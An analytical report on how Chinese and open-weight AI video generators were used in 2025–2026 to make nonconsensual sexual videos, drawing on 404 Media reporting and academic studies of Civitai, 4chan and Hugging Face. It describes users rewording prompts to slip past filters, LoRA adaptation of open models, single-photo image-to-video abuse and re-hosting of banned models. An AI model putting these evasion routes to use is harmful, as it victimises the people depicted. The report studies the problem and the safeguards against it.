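# Open-weight and Chinese AI video generators and the spread of nonconsensual sexual videos, 2025

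## What 404 Media reported and how the hosted video services were misused

By early 2025, artificial intelligence tools could make a short sexual video of a person from one photograph and little more than a typed sentence. Most of these tools were free or cheap. The news site 404 Media documented their use in two articles, in February and March 2025, and traced most of them to Chinese companies. They included consumer apps that anyone could open in a browser, and models that the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent had published for anyone to download and alter.

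Researchers and lawmakers class such videos as nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning real or synthetic sexual pictures or videos of someone who did not agree to them. The 404 Media articles mainly cover one kind of NCII, AI-made sexual videos of real, identifiable people ("nonconsensual sexual videos" for short).

A video generator is a model trained on a huge collection of footage so that it can produce new footage on request. Most current generators start with random noise and refine it in small steps into a sequence of frames. In text-to-video, the user only describes a scene, while in image-to-video the user also supplies a still picture and describes how it should move. Image-to-video made it possible to target private individuals, because a single uploaded photo of anyone is enough. A model working from text alone can imitate only faces that appeared often in its training footage,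 which in practice means famous ones. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI "nudification" on the forum 4chan, lists Alibaba's Wan and Tencent's Hunyuan among the open models that can animate a single photograph this way.

A hosted service runs its model on the company's own computers. Users send in a picture and a request and get a clip back, so the company can see and block both what they submit and what the model produces. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the trained numbers (the weights), and people run the model on their own machines, where the company can't see or block anything. "Guardrail" is the usual word for any measure against forbidden content in either setting.

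### The two reports

Alibaba released Wan 2.1 on a Tuesday in late February 2025. According to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*, hobbyists who make AI pornography adopted it in about 24 hours and had already shared dozens of short videos. These videos came from a general pornography community. In a separate group devoted to nonconsensual material, the article described mostly excitement about the model. One Telegram user compared Wan favourably with Tencent's HunyuanVideo, which was already popular there after its release in December. The article is therefore good evidence that hobbyists adopted Wan quickly and that people in the nonconsensual group were eager to use it, but weaker evidence that anyone had already used it to target real victims.

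In 404 Media's March investigation, *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn*, Emanuel Maiberg found that several generators, mostly from Chinese companies, lacked the most basic guardrails, and that people in online communities were already using them widely to make nonconsensual sexual videos. Most of the clips came from mainstream tools whose makers had millions of dollars in venture capital. Others came from open models, which were free but took more technical skill to use.

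On 404 Media's podcast *We're Not Ready for Chinese AI Video Generators*, Maiberg described monitoring the chat rooms where people make and trade nonconsensual sexual material. He visited them the day OpenAI first showed its video generator Sora, in February 2024. The users badly wanted Sora but could not get it, because OpenAI held it back for months and then released it with strict guardrails. Over the following year, competitors rushed out their own generators, and Maiberg saw the same users find the weak points in each and move from tool to tool.

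When asked what people were making, Maiberg said that if he put all the videos into a spreadsheet, the most common type would probably be female celebrities undressing. He described the volume as "mountains". His reporting shows that the tools worked for this purpose and that people routinely used them for it. He did not count the videos or victims, or report how often the services refused such requests. What a reporter sees in a trading channel is also probably biased toward celebrities, because people trade what others want. A reporter there would not see a video that someone made from a classmate's photograph and kept private.

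The coverage names three hosted services, PixVerse, Hailuo and Pika. Maiberg thought PixVerse was the most popular for this use. It belongs to AIsphere, a Beijing company whose head used to run machine vision at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. CyberMaterial's *AI Tools Fuel Nonconsensual Porn Creation* (2025), a summary of the investigation dated 7 March, adds Hailuo and Pika. Hailuo comes from MiniMax, a Shanghai company, and accepts a photo, a text request or both, according to SlashGear's *What Exactly Is Minimax's Hailuo AI & Is It Safe To Use?* Pika is American, and Maiberg also discussed it on the podcast. Neither the podcast nor the summary mentions Kling, the well-known generator from the Chinese video company Kuaishou.

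### Where a hosted service can step in

A company can first check the uploaded picture, but Maiberg acknowledged that this is hard because it requires training further models to recognise a person, or nudity, in an image. Even a good nudity detector would do little at this stage, because the starting picture is often innocent. His co-host gave the example of a red-carpet photograph, which no service could sensibly ban. A face-matching system might catch celebrities, but it would miss private people whose faces are in no database, and a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has consented. Maiberg's impression was that the services he looked at were not doing this screening.

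Text prompts are easier to filter. A company can block celebrities' names and nicknames along with a list of sexual terms, which Maiberg called a fairly easy way to remove a lot of bad content. In 2024, users got around such a filter by rewording their requests to get sexual images of a pop star from Microsoft Designer. The large companies then improved their filters, but according to Maiberg, the newer video companies had not caught up. CyberMaterial also mentions users sharing ways around Pika's prompt filter, so at least Pika had one. Blocking names does not help with image-to-video, however, because the photograph already identifies the person and the prompt doesn't need to name them.

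The services have the least excuse for failing to check the finished video. A company that forbids all explicit content only needs to detect nudity or sex before delivering the file, regardless of who is in the clip, whether that person agreed, or how the user phrased the request. Hany Farid, a professor at UC Berkeley who specialises in synthetic media, told 404 Media that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E had "pretty good semantic guardrails" on requests and also filtered the resulting images. He added that output filtering was by then relatively standard, and that Facebook, Instagram and YouTube used it to limit uploads of sexual material. His examples are mostly of still images, and checking a video takes more computing because it has many frames, but YouTube checks videos routinely. Explicit clips were reaching users of PixVerse, Hailuo and Pika in early 2025, so these companies' checks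 on finished videos were either missing or too weak.

The last check is on the user's account. A company can suspend people who keep trying to make forbidden clips, and it knows more about them than any outsider does. But account penalties depend on the earlier checks, because a service can't penalize someone for a clip it failed to detect.

Some companies add safeguards earlier, while developing the model. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from the American video company Runway, describes screening sexual content, of adults as well as minors, out of training data and stress-testing each model before release. This is Runway's own account of its practice, but the reasoning is sound, because a model trained on little sexual footage will tend to be worse at producing it, whatever the user types.

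Apple and Google could also restrict these services, since people reach many of them through the companies' app stores. Maiberg said he named the companies behind the services, while withholding the working prompts, partly to put pressure on the two stores. CyberMaterial described both stores as slow to act. Later tests of related kinds of app suggest the stores remained a weak barrier. According to Indicator's report on a working paper, researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109 could produce sexual deepfakes, while 16 more refused only some attempts. In 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could digitally undress women. These findings don't measure PixVerse or Hailuo directly, but they make it hard to believe that store review would have stopped them.

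### Replies, rules and later changes

Neither the podcast nor CyberMaterial's summary includes a reply from AIsphere, MiniMax or Pika. In its terms for developers who build on its model, PixVerse forbids pornographic and erotic content and forging a person's likeness, and promises to check generated videos with automated tools and human reviewers. Atlas Cloud's *PixVerse Blocked Your Prompt Again?* dates those terms to 5 January 2025, two months before the investigation. They cover developers and not the consumer app, but they show that the company had written rules against such content while people were making the videos.

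PixVerse's *Community Guidelines* carry a revision date of 20 March 2025, about two weeks after the March article. They prohibit graphic sexual content, with penalties ranging from a warning to a permanent ban. AIsphere may have been responding to the press, though the date alone does not show which lines were new. The company's May 2026 terms go further by expressly prohibiting sexual or sexually suggestive content of other people without their consent.

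Whether the filters themselves got tighter is a separate question, and the answer differs by company:

| Service | Rules on sexual content | Evidence of tighter filtering by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PixVerse | Ban in developer terms (January 2025), guidelines (March 2025) and consumer terms (May 2026) | Documented checks on text, uploads and finished clips; no outside test |
| Hailuo | Separate video terms apply | None either way |
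| Kling | Ban on nudity and pornography, according to a vendor | Resellers call it strict; no test data |

According to Atlas Cloud, PixVerse's technical documents describe controls at every point where the service could step in: it screens text, uploaded images and input video, reviews the finished clip, and suspends accounts that trigger the filters too often. Atlas Cloud sells access to PixVerse and relied on these documents, so its account is decent evidence that the checks exist but doesn't establish how much they catch. It is unclear how many of the checks existed in early 2025. A promise of automated and human review in January of that year evidently did not prevent the abuse Maiberg saw, which is a reason to want an outside test before assuming that the checks described in the 2026 documents work better.

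There is less evidence about Hailuo. MiniMax's *Terms of Service* refer users to separate video terms, but that reference gives no information about filtering. CometAPI and Atlas Cloud, which both sell access to AI models, describe Kling's moderation as strict. CometAPI's *Can Kling AI do NSFW?* describes a strict ban on nudity and pornography, and Atlas Cloud rates Kling's moderation among the strictest of any major video model. In its community rules, Kling AI (2026) asks users to respect other people's rights of reputation, likeness and privacy. The 2025 reporting contains no finding about Kling, so there is no earlier failure against which to measure improvement.

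The American service Pika also has a written ban on sexual content involving real people without their consent, including deepfake pornography, according to ConductAtlas' *Nonconsensual Deepfake and Sexual Content Prohibition*, an entry in a database of platform policies.

Hosts can restrict their services when they want to. 404 Media's *4chan Is Using TikTok Owner ByteDance's Hidden AI App to Generate Porn* reports that ByteDance switched off image generation in its assistant Cici AI after a reporter asked about users making pornography with it. Disney and Paramount Skydance sent ByteDance legal demands over its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and the company promised safeguards against copyrighted characters and celebrity deepfakes, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). TechNode's *ByteDance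 adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports that the company added new safeguards in August after a dispute with the studios' trade association. Private people whose photographs have been animated have no trade association to act for them.

### How far the problem was Chinese

404 Media put "Chinese" in its March headline and wrote in its podcast notes of "far fewer safeguards than their American counterparts". Chinese law is not lax on synthetic media, so lax law does not explain the reported difference. According to ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*, China was the first country to write rules specifically for synthetic media, in 2022. In March 2025 its internet regulator added labelling rules, effective that September, which require visible labels at the start and end of an AI-made video and a machine-readable tag in the file. PixVerse's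 developer terms also reflect Chinese regulation. Their list of forbidden content begins with opposition to the constitution's basic principles and threats to national security, with pornography eighth and violations of portrait rights ninth.

Labels would not have helped the victims much, because a sexual video of a real woman humiliates her even when it is correctly labelled as synthetic. ChinaTalk also found that the labelling rules were poorly enforced and that unlabelled AI video was widespread on Chinese social media. Caixin Global's *China Grapples With Its Own Epidemic of Deepfake Porn and Fraud* (2026) reports that safeguards inside China apply mainly to the large platforms, and that individual developers avoid them by using open-source models from abroad. Western reporters describe roughly the same problem with Chinese models.

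Commercial motive seems a better explanation than language for why services from a strictly regulated country filtered so badly for users elsewhere. Maiberg thought the newcomers' only competitive strategy was to reach the market before more careful rivals. ChinaTalk says of the industry as a whole that heavy restrictions would make it harder to win users outside China. Neither source has internal company evidence of a commercial motive. On the podcast, Maiberg also offered what he called an unproven guess, that the companies may have built good word filters for Chinese and poor ones for English. That could explain failures to filter text, but not failures to filter the finished videos, because nudity looks the same in every language.

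Companies in the United States have the same motive. According to Maiberg, Pika could produce clips more explicit than those he associated with PixVerse. In August 2025, The Verge reported that Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora had safeguards against sexual content and celebrity deepfakes, while Grok Imagine, from Elon Musk's company xAI, readily produced both. National origin is a poor explanation for weak safeguards, although most of the poorly guarded services in early 2025 were Chinese.

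The label "Chinese" fits the open-weight models better, since large Chinese companies developed both Wan and HunyuanVideo, but the developer's nationality soon stops mattering because other people run the models. On 5 May 2025, Maiberg (2025) described one result in *AI bot on Telegram allegedly fuels gender-based abuse*, a bot on the messaging app Telegram that made a single type of nonconsensual sexual video. The bot ran on an open video model released the month before and gained 115,016 users in a few weeks, 404 Media reported. It was as easy to use as any hosted app, but its operator had set it up to produce what PixVerse's rules forbid. Telegram removed it only after the article came out.

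## How open-weight video models are adapted and how much abuse comes from them

The Telegram bot ran on an open model, so any filtering was up to its operator. Developers of open models sometimes include a filter. Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a classifier meant to block sexual pictures, but this was a separate component that users could simply switch off. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) concludes that external filters on open-weight models are weak safeguards and that usage terms are effectively unenforceable. Developers have no way to see who is breaking those terms.

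Developers can't recall a model once its weights are public. If Alibaba took down the official Wan files, existing copies would still work, and anyone who had one could upload it again. The people who make abusive videos are often several steps removed from the developer. One person modifies the base model (the general-purpose version that the developer released) and republishes it, someone else builds an app or a bot on the modified version, and customers may never learn which model they are using.

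### LoRA: changing a large model with a small file

Most modifications are a form of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples to make it better at something it previously did badly. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's billions of parameters and produces a new file as large as the original. Few hobbyists can afford this, so they mostly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft developed for language models (*LoRA*, 2021). The small file this method produces is also called a LoRA.

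Most of a neural network's parameters sit in weight matrices, which are grids of numbers that multiply the data passing through a layer. If W is one of these matrices and x is the input, the layer computes Wx. Fine-tuning adds some change to W. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change needed for a narrow task has a simple structure, so that the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, can approximate it. The adapted layer then computes:

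h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The person doing the training sets r, the rank, far below d and k. Training adjusts B and A and leaves W unchanged.

A 5,120 by 5,120 matrix W, a realistic size for a large video model, has 26,214,400 parameters. At rank 32, B and A each have 5,120 × 32 = 163,840 parameters, for a total of 327,680, or 1.25% of the original. Their product BA is still a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, so it can change every entry in W, though the low rank limits how independently the entries can change.

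That limit has little effect on performance. On one language model, Hu and colleagues trained 0.8 million parameters instead of 355 million and got an average score of 89.0 on a standard set of language tests, compared with 88.9 for full fine-tuning.

LoRA makes training cheaper mainly by saving memory. Training software normally keeps running records for every parameter it adjusts, but frozen parameters don't need them. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

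Adaptation reduces file size even more. The Microsoft team adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, at rank 4, and the resulting file was 35 megabytes instead of 350 gigabytes. A hundred adapted versions of the model would need about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. The reduction in the rank-32 example above is smaller, at eightyfold per matrix, but it still turns a very large download into a file people can easily share.

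Users can also add a LoRA's update, BA, to the base model's weights and subtract it again, so they can download the base model once and then collect small LoRA files for different purposes. Many of these files have harmless uses, such as imitating a drawing style. A LoRA does nothing without its base model, which supplies nearly all of the ability to render people and movement.

### Why one photograph is now enough

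A likeness LoRA reproduces one person's appearance, and training one takes many pictures of that person. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone*, earlier research on image models found that as few as 20 clear photographs could be enough. Anyone can find that many of a film star. The requirement gives private people only weak protection, because a former partner or classmate could probably find enough good pictures even though a stranger might not.

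Image-to-video removes the need to train anything on the target. A LoRA that depicts a sexual act rather than a particular person can still work with a picture of anybody. A ban on likeness LoRAs therefore does not block this method.

Image-to-video generation should widen the range of victims. When abuse required a likeness LoRA, one person could train one for a celebrity and many others could reuse it, but few people would do that work for a woman whom only they knew. With image-to-video, targeting her takes no more effort than targeting a celebrity.

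### Which models people use for sexual content

Hobbyists took up Wan 2.1 within a day of its release, but early interest is a poor predictor of lasting use. Kamachee and colleagues tried to measure use in late 2025, in a study published that December and revised in January 2026. They chose ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site. They then counted search results for each family's name on six Reddit forums, three for ordinary AI art and three for sexual material. They ran the same searches on the adapted models on Civitai, a model-sharing site popular for sexual content, and on an archive of Civitai's models. They also counted videos on Civitai.

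For each measure, the researchers calculated a model family's share of the ordinary results ("safe for work", or SFW) and of the sexual results ("not safe for work", or NSFW), then divided the NSFW share by the SFW share. A ratio above 1 means that the family appears in sexual content more than its general popularity would predict. The table gives both shares and the ratio for the four families that the researchers singled out as disproportionately used for sexual content.

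| Model family | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8%, 40.1% (2.54) | 41.2%, 62.0% (1.50) | 90.6%, 94.1% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0%, 45.5% (1.90) | 8.8%, 7.8% (0.89) | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7%, 6.0% (0.70) | 23.7%, 15.9% (0.67) | 3.3%, 4.9% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 10.9%, 0.5% (0.04) | 2.5%, 5.9% (2.33) | 6.1%, 1.0% (0.17) |

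Wan is the only one of the four with a ratio above 1 on every measure. On Civitai, however, it accounted for 94% of sexual videos and 91% of ordinary ones, a ratio of 1.04. Its large share of the sexual videos is therefore consistent with its general popularity among people on the site who made videos with open models.

A model with 91% of the ordinary videos could not score above about 1.10 on this ratio even if it had produced every sexual video. All the other families together made up 9.4% of ordinary videos and 5.9% of sexual ones, so the dominant family probably still has some tilt toward sexual use.

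The tilt looks much stronger on Reddit, but the Reddit figures are rougher. The researchers searched by keyword, and words such as "Wan" or "Cosmos" (another model family) can appear in posts unrelated to video models. The result also depends on which six forums they picked. Stable Video Diffusion, from Stability AI, had a larger share of the sexual results on Reddit than Wan did, which doesn't fit well with the view that the problem is specifically Chinese.

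The figures support the claim of disproportionate use for Wan and, to some extent, for Stable Video Diffusion, but hardly for HunyuanVideo or LTX-Video. HunyuanVideo's ratio is below 1 on two of the three measures and averages about 0.95 across all three. LTX-Video averages about 0.85, and it gets that high only because of one measure.

None of these numbers measure nonconsensual material. Searching for it raises ethical and legal problems, so Kamachee and colleagues assumed that a model's use for NSFW content tracks its use for NCII. This is plausible because both uses rely on the same abilities, but NSFW content also includes depictions of invented people and consenting adults, and nobody knows whether the nonconsensual share is the same for every model. The assumption is especially weak for Civitai, which banned models of real people in May 2025, months before the researchers ran their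 searches.

### What people made on 4chan

More direct evidence comes from a 4chan board where users post a picture of someone and ask others to make sexual imagery of that person. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, published in June 2026, Chi Cui, Yixin Wu and Yang Zhang collected 3,661 threads from the board, covering 27 January to 8 March 2026. They identified 24,105 AI-made sexual items, of which 8,203 were videos, or about 200 videos a day. Still images were more common, probably because video costs more to make. The researchers estimated that a clip from a recent version of Wan cost about 17 times as much as an image when bought through the paid online service.

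The researchers sorted the still images with automatic detectors. For the videos, they checked a random sample of 200, found that more than 98% were AI-generated sexual content, and counted all 8,203. This seems reasonable given the board's purpose, though they did not check consent case by case.

Private people appeared in about 60% of the videos and 53% of the images. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to distinguish celebrities from private people, and it was right on 88 of 100 test images. At that error rate, if every mistake labeled a celebrity as a private person, the true share for videos could be just under half. Private people were therefore probably the majority in the videos, but this isn't certain. About three quarters of the 16,876 requests that the researchers identified were also for private people, though that figure relies partly on the same classifier.

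It is harder to say whether the targets have changed over time. The researchers found that 55.8% of targets overall were private people, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies, and call this a significant shift. But some of the difference must come from comparing sites with different rules, because the earlier studies dealt largely with places built around celebrities, including a marketplace that allowed no other targets.

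In the 4chan data, SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion with many celebrity likeness LoRAs, accounted for 36.4% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of private people. Wan accounted for 61.0% of the videos of celebrities and 70.7% of those of private people. This is what one would expect if likeness LoRAs mattered for still images and a single photograph was usually enough for video. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not see how people had made each clip.

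A commercial classifier from the company Hive attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo, so these two Chinese open-weight models together accounted for nearly three quarters. The researchers ran the classifier on five random frames from each video and assigned the video to the model identified in the most frames. They chose Hive because earlier research had found it the best automatic tool for telling AI images from real ones. Identifying which model made a video is a different task, and they report no accuracy figure for it.

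The median clip length of 5.9 seconds is roughly consistent with Wan 2.1, whose official examples run for about 5.1 seconds, but it would also fit other generators with similar limits. Wan's lead over HunyuanVideo is so large that moderate classifier errors would probably not change the order, though I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

A few very active users also strongly affect these figures. Sixty-one users who posted under a name made 4,981 of the items, about a fifth of the total, and one of them made 780. If several of the most active producers prefer Wan, its share of videos will be much higher than its share of users. About 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, so it is impossible to tell how many people made the other items.

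The largest limitation is that the data come from one forum over 41 days, where open models would be expected to dominate. Most people who post requests there can't make the material themselves, and those who answer tend to have the hardware and skill to run a model at home. People who use a hosted app don't need to ask anyone, and what they make may never reach a public board.

Hosted services can also produce abuse on a far larger scale. *From Celebrities to Anyone* cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that people used xAI's Grok to generate about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. "Sexualised" is a broader category than the explicit material counted on 4chan, and the Grok figure covers still images. Even so, Wan's 66.5% is not a share of all nonconsensual sexual videos, and nobody has measured that share.

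### AI videos of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, has published the largest growth figure. In January 2026 it announced that photorealistic AI videos of such abuse had risen 26,362%, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025 (*AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, 2026). IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) gives the rise as 26,385%, based on a final 2025 count of 3,443. The three extra videos add 23 percentage points because the 2024 count was so small.

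The percentage is therefore nearly useless, but the increase is large. The Japan Times reported 1,286 such videos in the first half of 2025, against two in the same period of 2024. That leaves more than 2,100 for the second half, so the count rose during the year. The 1,286 videos were clustered on only 210 webpages.

The increase is smaller when measured in reports instead of individual videos. Reports containing realistic AI material, including images, rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). AI videos made up about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos that the organisation assessed in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. Of the AI videos, 65% fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the videos made without AI.

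The timing fits the release of HunyuanVideo in December 2024 and Wan in February 2025, but the IWF does not break down its counts by generator. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, its analysts found 202 models available for download, including some that reproduced the likenesses of identified victims. They also found numerous websites with no safeguards that could make an abusive video from a single image of a child. Such websites may run on open-weight models, so it is hard to divide the total between open models and online services.

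The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) pointed out that the available update for 2026 covers only still images. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. A British service that helps children get faked sexual images of themselves removed received 420 reports from them in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that these include images faked by any method, so AI may not have produced all of them.

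## How model-sharing sites spread the adapted models and what bans achieved

To use a LoRA, people have to find it and know which base model it fits, and model-sharing sites let them do both. On Civitai, which specialises in tools for making AI pictures, every model has its own page with searchable tags, sample pictures and a download count. The site also has guides to training new models. Users without a powerful computer can generate pictures on Civitai itself and pay with a site currency called Buzz.

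Civitai started in 2022 and had about 3 million registered users by November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 231,252 models there in January 2025. Fewer than 10,000 could make pictures by themselves, and the rest were adapters (LoRAs and similar add-ons). Wagner and Cetinic point out that users of such a site share tools rather than finished pictures, so one upload can lead to any number of images that the site never sees.

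### Likeness models before the ban

The best count of likeness models comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute. It found 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Wagner and Cetinic put the share of adapters that copy a particular person at about 15%, or roughly 33,000. The two figures are close enough that the order of magnitude is probably right.

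Hawkins and colleagues counted only image models, and nobody else seems to have counted video LoRAs that depict real people. The image figures still matter for video because the same sites host both kinds of file and mostly apply the same rules to them.

The often-quoted finding that 96% of these models target women comes from a smaller set of 2,083 likeness models on Civitai and Hugging Face, which the Oxford researchers labelled by hand. The share is probably similar in the full collection, since 97 of Civitai's 100 most downloaded celebrity models depicted women. Not all the targets were famous. One woman whose model was tagged "Celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

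It is harder to tell how many of the models people used to make sexual pictures. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" but only 46 models "nsfw". Civitai's rules at the time gave uploaders a reason not to label models as sexual. The site banned sexual or suggestive pictures of real people from its pages, but it allowed models that could produce them, provided the sample pictures were not sexual or suggestive. The rule did not address what people made after downloading the models.

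Uploading was concentrated. All the celebrity models came from only 2,804 accounts, about half of which had posted just one, while one account had posted 975. A site that wanted to slow the supply could have started with a few dozen accounts. Money doesn't explain much of the uploading, because tips for all the celebrity models totaled about $1,500.

Civitai also let users post a paid "bounty" describing a model or picture they wanted, which others competed to supply. Ghosh and colleagues, at Indiana University and Stanford, collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. More than 60% were for a LoRA. Nearly half of all requests, and 69% of those for videos, were for NSFW content.

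The researchers confirmed 323 requests for depictions of real people, 289 of them for women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but that number probably understates the sexual demand, because a buyer who receives a nonsexual likeness LoRA can use it for anything. The paid market was still a minor source of supply. Sexual bounties paid $6 on average, and the 323 requests came over more than a year, while tens of thousands of models were available for free.

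Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but users kept posting them. The site also had a standard notice limiting pages that involved a real person's likeness to work-safe images. This notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests for real people but only 58% of the sexual ones.

### May 2025

Civitai had already lost one supplier over its content. OctoML, which ran its image generation, ended the relationship in December 2023, days after a 404 Media investigation, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. Civitai kept allowing likeness models for another 17 months.

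Pressure from payment companies had more effect. In response, Civitai first banned several categories of extreme sexual content, stopped users from earning money on content depicting real people, and made such content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May 2025, a generator on Civitai turned out to be making sexual videos of real people, which the company blamed on a "configuration issue".

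Despite its earlier concessions, Civitai lost its card payment processor, and on Monday 19 May it announced that it would "pause" card payments from Friday 23 May. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that from then on users would be unable to buy Buzz or start new memberships. That Friday, Civitai also announced a ban on models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. According to Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company attributed the ban partly to new AI regulations in the United States and Europe, and the decision came amid growing pressure from payment firms.

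I think payment pressure mostly explains the ban. The pressure came first and had already forced weaker restrictions on the same kind of content, and a site that sells credits can't operate for long without payment processing. In July 2025 the competing model-sharing site Tensor.Art also "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

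New law is a weaker explanation. The US Congress had just passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the Act did not require Civitai to delete LoRAs. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act covers people who publish nonconsensual sexual images and platforms that host them, but not those who supply the tools. Platforms also had a year before their takedown duties began. Civitai may still have acted because of what it expected lawmakers to do.

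Press reports probably influenced Civitai through its suppliers. 404 Media had covered abuse on the site since 2023 without getting likeness models removed, but its reporting gave OctoML a reason to stop working with Civitai and may have given the payment firms one too. There is no direct evidence of the payment firms' motives. The account of their pressure comes from Civitai, which had an interest in presenting an unpopular decision as forced.

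### Where the deleted models went

Civitai enforced the ban by deleting at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which used data from Wagner and Cetinic. This is well above the Oxford count, probably in part because users had kept uploading models, including nearly 2,400 of celebrities in December 2024 alone.

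Civitai gave uploaders a short notice period, and some users used it to make copies. They organised on the chat service Discord, where hundreds of members were still finding and re-uploading models in July. By then 404 Media had traced more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind. That is about a tenth of what Civitai removed, and it is a minimum because it includes only the copies the reporter found.

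The files on Hugging Face had generic names, so a search there for a celebrity would not turn them up. A separate website matched the old Civitai listings to the new copies. Moderators who relied on names and descriptions would have missed nearly all of them, but they could have looked for the files themselves. Civitai gives every model a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents, and the reporter found the copies using a list of deleted models that included these fingerprints. Hugging Face could have checked new uploads against the same list. This check catches only exact copies, which is what the archivists were uploading.

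Hawkins and colleagues thought the models broke Hugging Face's rules, because the company's policy forbids content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. But 404 Media found nothing in the policy that expressly banned likeness models, only sexual content made without consent. Hugging Face did not answer the outlet's questions.

A week later Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found models on the site that were harder to defend, including one openly meant for making sexual pictures of a teenage-looking actress. It also found a model for making videos of her, stored among many pornographic models. The video model's description alluded to a film from when she was 15. This one file shows that the re-uploads included video models, but not how many. After Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of addresses, the company removed some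 of the models. The video model and the accounts of the most prolific uploaders stayed up. A spokesperson said the company's team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they knew of.

The copies were still in use in early 2026. *From Celebrities to Anyone* traced the models that 4chan users recommended to one another and found that nearly all the sexual ones came through a single public archive. Of the models shared there, 63.0% had been deleted from their original site at least once and could still be downloaded. The researchers collected only links that still worked, so this figure is not the share of deleted models that survive. It does show that deletion by the original host often makes little difference to people who know where the archive is.

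### What the ban achieved

Medeiros and colleagues come closest to measuring the ban's effects. They collected 282,154 posts from a long-running 4chan discussion about making this material and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums. The data run from 9 June 2025, about two weeks after the ban, to 21 November 2025.

On 4chan, mentions of models, LoRAs and other resources rose in July and August. The researchers suggest that sharing had moved there from Civitai. That could be right, but the rise was brief, they have no figures from before the ban, and their June count is missing the first eight days, which would make July look busier even if activity hadn't changed.

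Users' posts are better evidence. In July one user complained of being unable to find LoRAs of two celebrities and said that people had been making private ones since the ban. Before the ban, the user could have checked Civitai in seconds. The guides users shared linked to 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities, a tiny fraction of what Civitai had offered, and many of the guides had gone offline by the time the researchers finished their paper.

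This kind of extra difficulty matters because most people who want the material can't make it. Three quarters of the requests for resources on 4chan were for tools to generate it independently. Few requests for finished pictures succeeded. The researchers found that only 62 of 17,702 got a reply supplying one. Their automatic method misses some replies, so the true number is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change this conclusion. A newcomer who can't find a ready-made model or get someone else to do the work may give up.

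Some newcomers learned to make the material themselves. Of 71 named 4chan users who began posting their own material during the study, 40 had previously exchanged messages with someone who taught or shared resources. This doesn't prove that the teaching led them to start, since keen users would be more likely both to ask questions and to start posting. More than 95% of posts were anonymous, so the 71 may not be typical. A ban on sharing also can't stop people from training their own models. When one user asked how to make sexual pictures of people they knew, another replied that they had trained LoRAs of every girl they knew, files that had never been on Civitai.

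Others could use commercial "nudify" apps instead of downloading models. Users of the Reddit forums promoted 54 of these apps, often with referral links that earned the posters free credits. When the most mentioned app changed its terms in October to let it cancel those rewards, mentions of it fell sharply, though some users moved to competitors. Like the Civitai ban, this suggests that a company can quickly make its own service less useful for abuse but has little influence over the alternatives.

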